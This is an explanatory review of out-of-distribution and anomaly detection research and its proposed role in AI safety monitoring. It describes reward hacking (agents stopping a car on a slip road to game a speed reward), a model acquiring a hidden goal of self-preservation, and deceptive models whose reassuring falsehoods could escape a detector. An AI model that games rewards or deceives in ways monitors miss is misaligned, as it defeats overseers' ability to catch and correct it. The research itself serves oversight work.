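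Suppose every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example. With τ = 1 and training values of 2 and 3.5, it accepts everything from 1 to 4.5. Such a detector never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as examples accumulate. This makes detection non-uniformly learnable, and uniformly learnable if the ID inputs also lie within a region of known maximum width. Garov and Chaudhuri proved similar results for distributions that don't overlap and have sufficiently smooth densities.

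They also strengthened one of the negative results by showing that a lack of overlap doesn't by itself make detection learnable, even non-uniformly. In their counterexample, the right detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and no finite sample of ID data reveals which number is missing. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when learning is possible. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting everything gives an error rate of 10%, and no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below 9% across all non-overlapping pairs.

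The theorems therefore allow for useful detectors, but only under assumptions about the OOD data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD inputs. But an operator usually doesn't know τ, and the gap has to exist in the representation the detector uses. A classifier's features may be nearly identical for a dog and a cat that are easy to tell apart in a photograph.

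### What classifier scores measure

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small ResNet trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, which a network can do without learning any difference between cats and dogs. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

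"Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions" argues that detectors based on supervised classifiers don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature methods measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and logit methods measure how uncertain the classifier is about which of its labels to assign.

To estimate how much of the error any feature-based method could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on labeled features from both ID and OOD images. They ran the test on four ImageNet models and three OOD datasets. On the harder datasets, even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two groups, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. Still, a detector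 that has never seen the OOD data is unlikely to do much better than the oracle.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle partly because they used irrelevant features. When the researchers used the OOD data to choose which directions in the features to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them reliably in advance.

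Logit methods have a different weakness. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly uncertain. These photographs are ID, but the methods separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also often confident about pictures of striped textures, which are OOD, and detection was close to chance. Li and colleagues found that MSP accepted about two-thirds of OOD images on 14 ImageNet models. On the same models, three other logit scores also accepted more than 60% on average.

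Some of their examples are less damaging than others. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so these pairs aren't OOD under the label rule, and accepting them may be right.

A score can also be useful when it measures something other than whether an input is out of distribution, as long as the two usually agree. Li and colleagues acknowledge that methods using such scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but their experiments show that the agreement can fail badly, which is a good reason to test it for each application. If the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, label uncertainty may even be the better guide.

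#### What scale can repair

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, including some that their labels don't require, and this helps with OOD detection. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet, MSP accepted 77.4% of the images as in-distribution with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model tested. Using the largest logit instead of MSP reduced the share for DINOv2 to 44.8%.

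But even for the largest model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. The best practical detector was further behind, mostly because of irrelevant features. Some of the gains from scale may also come from an easier test, because some models had already trained on the classes it treats as new. Li and colleagues saw a sharp improvement in models whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

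More ID data doesn't necessarily improve OOD detection. Bayesian methods estimate the uncertainty in a model's parameters, which some researchers use as a sign of OOD inputs. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, but OOD inputs remain just as possible. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

#### What an "other" class can repair

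The classifier could instead have an extra class for everything else, so that its output addresses the right question directly. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

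The extra class works much like Zhang and Wischik's proxy. Training a classifier to separate ID examples from a chosen set of outliers is one way to estimate a likelihood ratio, but the estimate is useful only if later OOD inputs resemble those outliers. An "other" class is therefore reasonable in a factory with a known list of faults, but less convincing for a self-driving car, where each unfamiliar object may be unlike the last. Outlier Exposure also relies on outside examples, but it has no extra class, so it can signal that an input is OOD only through uncertainty about the ID labels.

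### A failure caused by the benchmark

Sometimes a detector scores badly because the benchmark is mislabeled. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a detector whose AUROC on scanned documents was 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The benchmark labeled memos as OOD, but memos were in both the classifier's training data and the data used to fit the detector. The detector correctly treated them as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

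After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. Keeping the original classifier and replacing the memos with advertisements, which it had never trained on, raised the AUROC to 93.6%. Unlike the cat-and-dog overlap, this problem disappeared once the benchmark was corrected.

Balachandran turned the discovery into a test for the same mistake elsewhere. It flags a case when a classifier with access to the OOD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly, but the best detector without them has an AUROC below 65%. In controlled trials, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair. So this kind of leak probably doesn't explain the generally weak results on standard benchmarks.

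Correcting the benchmark didn't remove the gap that Li and colleagues found. In 19 clean settings, a classifier trained on labelled OOD examples separated ID from OOD data with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. Much of the necessary information was present in these cases, but the detectors couldn't reliably find it using ID data alone.

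## What anomaly detection is meant to do for AI safety

Most of the evidence about OOD detectors comes from image classifiers, but the argument for using them in AI safety extends to much more powerful systems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It places anomaly detection under monitoring, which aims to identify hazards, and lists OOD detection as one of several lines of research on anomaly detection.

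Hendrycks and colleagues drew on the example of organisations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations operate hazardous systems but still avoid most catastrophes, partly because detectors warn the operators of trouble. The researchers thought similar organisations might one day operate powerful AI systems and would need similar warnings.

Anomaly detectors are also meant to catch misuse. People who want to use a model for a cyberattack or for weapons research have a reason to try new methods, because developers can block familiar ones more easily. A filter trained on past attacks may miss a new kind, while an anomaly detector might flag it because it is unusual. The detector could then trigger a fail-safe, such as refusing the request, and pass the case to a person.

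Existing detectors fell well short of this goal. According to the 2021 agenda, the central problem was finding features that work for anomalies nobody has seen before. Detectors for large images still couldn't reliably flag even random noise. Detectors also need a low false-alarm rate, since operators who get too many alarms start to ignore them. An alarm alone gives operators little to act on, so the agenda called for detectors that help locate an anomaly's source and distinguish harmless anomalies from dangerous ones.

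### The existential-risk case

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* says little explicitly about existential risks, meaning those that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. Hendrycks explained in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, that the paper was written for machine-learning researchers, many of whom would have dismissed a paper about artificial general intelligence. He and his co-authors therefore avoided that term and kept existential risks implicit. Hendrycks wanted over a third of the field to work on safety, and expected interesting problems and prestige to attract more people than philosophical arguments would.

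In the same comments, Hendrycks called anomaly detection "indispensable" for reducing existential risks from deceptive AI systems, engineered microorganisms and "black balls" (technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them).

The 2021 agenda had already scored 12 problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection got 3, 2 and 3, and was the only problem with the top score for both importance and tractability. A 3 for importance meant that progress would directly reduce the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes, and a 3 for tractability meant there were obvious easy gains.

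*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) kept the first two scores but lowered tractability to 2. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote, gives the same three scores and suggests a reason for the lower tractability score. It describes detecting image anomalies as one of the hardest problems in image understanding, with even slower progress than on defending models against deliberate attacks. All these scores are rough judgments.

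Hendrycks and Mazeika explained the expected benefit with a standard formula from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), moving away from a city (less exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Anomaly detection reduces exposure, because operators who learn of a problem early can stop the system before it does more damage. For example, a detector might reveal that a new model has acquired an unexpected goal, such as preserving itself. The forum post adds other possible targets, including AI systems already causing harm on a small scale and new pathogens. Detectors might find new pathogens by continually scanning images and genetic sequences from hospitals.

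Another argument for detection research is that it doesn't have to make AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers against their ability to detect anomalies. The two were correlated, but some methods improved detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. According to the forum post, this is because most of the research takes a finished model and tries to extract a better anomaly score from it.

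Hendrycks and the post's other contributors also listed criticisms, without necessarily agreeing with them:

- A detector that notices a rogue AI system once the system is nearly unstoppable is no help.
- Detecting deception doesn't make a system honest, and engineers usually prefer preventing a hazard to protecting people from it.
- Better detection could make totalitarian government easier.
- More intelligent models will find anomalies easy to detect anyway.
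- Researchers pay little attention to anomalies that someone has designed to escape detection.

The post answers only the fourth criticism. It argues that even a superintelligence probably couldn't spot every rare disaster and new form of misuse immediately, so better detection could still give earlier warning. The first criticism seems more serious, because it applies even to a perfect detector. Its strength depends on whether dangerous systems cause smaller, visible problems first, which research on detectors can't settle. The second is a good reason not to rely on detection alone, but systems designed to be safer would still need a way to detect failures.

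### From strange images to misbehaving systems

Success with unusual images is weak evidence that a detector could find deception. An OOD detector looks for departures from the training data, but deception may not be a departure. If a model learned in training that false but reassuring answers earn approval, those answers are part of its normal behaviour, and a detector fitted to that behaviour is unlikely to flag them. It might instead flag an honest answer about an unusual topic. Detection is more promising when misbehaviour involves a change, such as a system acting differently after deployment. Even then, the change has to affect what the detector measures. Li and colleagues found with cats and dogs that a classifier's features can miss an obvious difference.

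Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that anomaly detection "could possibly" help detect deception in the future, a more cautious claim than "indispensable" suggests.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested detection of misbehaviour directly. They studied reward hacking, where an AI agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged normally, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which let motorway traffic move faster but left the car's passengers stuck.

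Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards. With four of them, the agents' behaviour shifted sharply as their networks grew, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning. This led the researchers to propose an anomaly detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy, which is learned behaviour that people have checked and found acceptable. It must then decide, without access to the true reward, whether other policies are acceptable or problematic.

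Their detectors let the unknown policy act and regularly compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have chosen in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

If the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.1 and the unknown one with probability 0.9, the distance is 0.4. Identical policies have a distance of 0, and policies that never choose the same action have a distance of 1. The detector takes either the mean of these distances over the run or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The table gives the results as AUROC.

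| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Motorway bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
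| COVID restrictions, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector worked well on every task. A third, which used the mean of a different distance, did worse than guessing on the COVID task, at 45.2%. A mean can hide a brief but serious difference. In a traffic run with 27 comparisons, a distance of 0.4 in one comparison and 0 in the rest gives a mean of 0.015 but a range of 0.4. An operator wouldn't know in advance which kind of difference to expect.

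The samples are also very small. The first task has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which make 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the AUROC by almost five points. More fundamentally, distance from a trusted policy doesn't measure harm. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so a much better one would also look anomalous.

#### Language-model agents

More recent work applies the idea to language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often with software tools. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) looks for plans that don't fit the task and plans whose steps don't form a sensible sequence. Averaging over all the steps dilutes a single bad one, much as the mean distance can in the traffic example. Advani instead trained a network both to match plans with tasks and to reconstruct the sequence of steps. A plan that the network reconstructs badly probably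 has an unusual structure.

The tests included artificially altered plans and real failures from security audits and multi-agent systems. On sets with equal numbers of good and faulty plans, the detector's F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.94, while standard unsupervised methods reached at most 0.69. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of faults caught. On outside benchmarks with unequal numbers of good and faulty plans, recall was between 0.86 and 0.92. Each check took 32 milliseconds, at least 17 times faster than asking another language model to judge the plan.

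*TraceAegis* (2025) classifies an agent's run as normal or abnormal from a log of its tool calls, including their inputs, outputs and order, so an operator can use it without access to the agent's prompts or internal reasoning. *TrajAD* (2026) also tries to find the step where a run went wrong, so that the agent can stop before the next step and return to the error instead of starting again. This addresses part of the 2021 request for detectors that locate an anomaly's source.

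These tests are much closer to the intended use than tests on strange images. But a faulty plan usually conflicts with its task or has an odd structure, while a deceptive agent's plan could look sensible.

### How many alarms would be real

A detector that scores well on balanced test sets can still raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalies. Its detector catches 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 9.5% of the ordinary inputs, the average rate for Outlier Exposure with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. It would then flag 95 anomalies and about 9,500 ordinary inputs.

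| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary inputs | 99,900 | about 9,490 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. At two minutes each, a person would need about 320 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, a hundredth of its current value.

False alarms can also outnumber real ones when a detector checks an agent's plans. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.9 on a test set with equal numbers of good and faulty plans has an F1 score of 0.9, similar to Advani's results, and wrongly flags 10% of the good plans. If only one plan in 1,000 is faulty, fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms are correct.

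A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If it passed on 95% of the real alarms but only 1% of the false ones, about 90 real alarms and 95 false ones would reach a person in the first example. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful if both use the same features. Still, the example shows why the triage called for in the 2021 agenda matters as much as a better detection score.

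The number of false alarms an operator can accept also depends on what each alarm triggers. More are acceptable if each one asks a user to confirm a request than if each one stops a factory. In their 2025 review of OOD detection for autonomous systems, Hodge and colleagues argue that when safety is at stake, a low rate of missed OOD inputs matters more than a high AUROC. They also warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead operators to distrust it.

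### Novelty or error

The calculation counts every alarm about an ordinary input as false, but an alarm about an ordinary input that the classifier gets wrong would be useful. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a runtime monitor, which accepts or rejects a model's predictions during use, by how well it rejects the wrong ones. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, so it depends on the model as well as the data.

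On this view, OOD detection is a substitute for the real goal. Researchers don't need a substitute when they test monitors on labelled data, because they can check which predictions were wrong. Guérin and colleagues found in simulations that even a perfect OOD detector would miss many errors and reject many correct answers.

The choice of goal also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors, but this advantage didn't show when they scored the monitors on detecting OOD inputs. An engineer who relied on the OOD scores could therefore have passed over the monitor that missed the fewest errors.

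The new goal also suggests fitting monitors only to training examples that the classifier gets right. Developers usually fit a monitor to all of the training data, including the classifier's errors. One of the networks in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these had unusual features that stretched the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%. The gain was small but consistent across the experiments.

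#### The case for flagging novelty

This argument is convincing when the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes and the test data resemble the data it will be used on. It is weaker for new classes, where the model's answer is always wrong. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect OOD detector never rejects a correct answer in that case, and they recommend including OOD inputs when testing for errors. The argument also doesn't cover uses where the goal is to detect novelty itself. A hospital that scans for new pathogens needs to know that a sample is unlike any known organism, whether or not a classifier has mislabelled it.

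Hodge and colleagues provide the best defense of OOD detection for autonomous systems. Before deployment, engineers write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Those conditions make up its operational design domain, such as the roads and weather that a self-driving car is designed for. Hodge and colleagues agree that an OOD input isn't necessarily unsafe, but the safety case doesn't cover the system outside its design domain, even if its next answer happens to be right. An alarm alerts the operator that the system has left the conditions the safety case covers. A record of past errors can't provide that warning for conditions that nobody tested.

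However, the design domain differs from the training data. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. An ordinary OOD detector might flag either sign, but engineers can deal with the Chinese sign by restricting where the car drives, while for the rare European sign they need to collect more data. Hodge and colleagues therefore also recommend OOD detection during development, where it can expose gaps in the training data and help decide whether a system is ready for release.

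Some novelty doesn't matter. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm even though it has nothing to do with the task, so they favour detectors that ignore irrelevant features. This partly aligns their view with that of Guérin and colleagues, because deciding what is relevant requires some idea of what would cause a failure.

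In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) found experimentally that it is hard to separate harmless out-of-distribution (OOD) events from potentially unsafe ones for agents that learn by trial and error. They also found that standard evaluations can mislead, depending on how researchers define an unknown event. These agents have no list of classes, so researchers can't define an unknown event as "a new class".

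Haider and colleagues propose that engineers define the operating domain and work out how unknown events could arise in it before designing a detector and setting its threshold. The last step is to choose a fallback policy for when the detector raises an alarm. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined such policies with detection, but Hodge and colleagues describe several recent examples. One of these, AESOP, compares a robot's situation with its previous experience and uses a language model to help select a fallback. Doing nothing is sometimes safe enough, but a car at motorway speed needs a fallback that keeps steering while it slows down.
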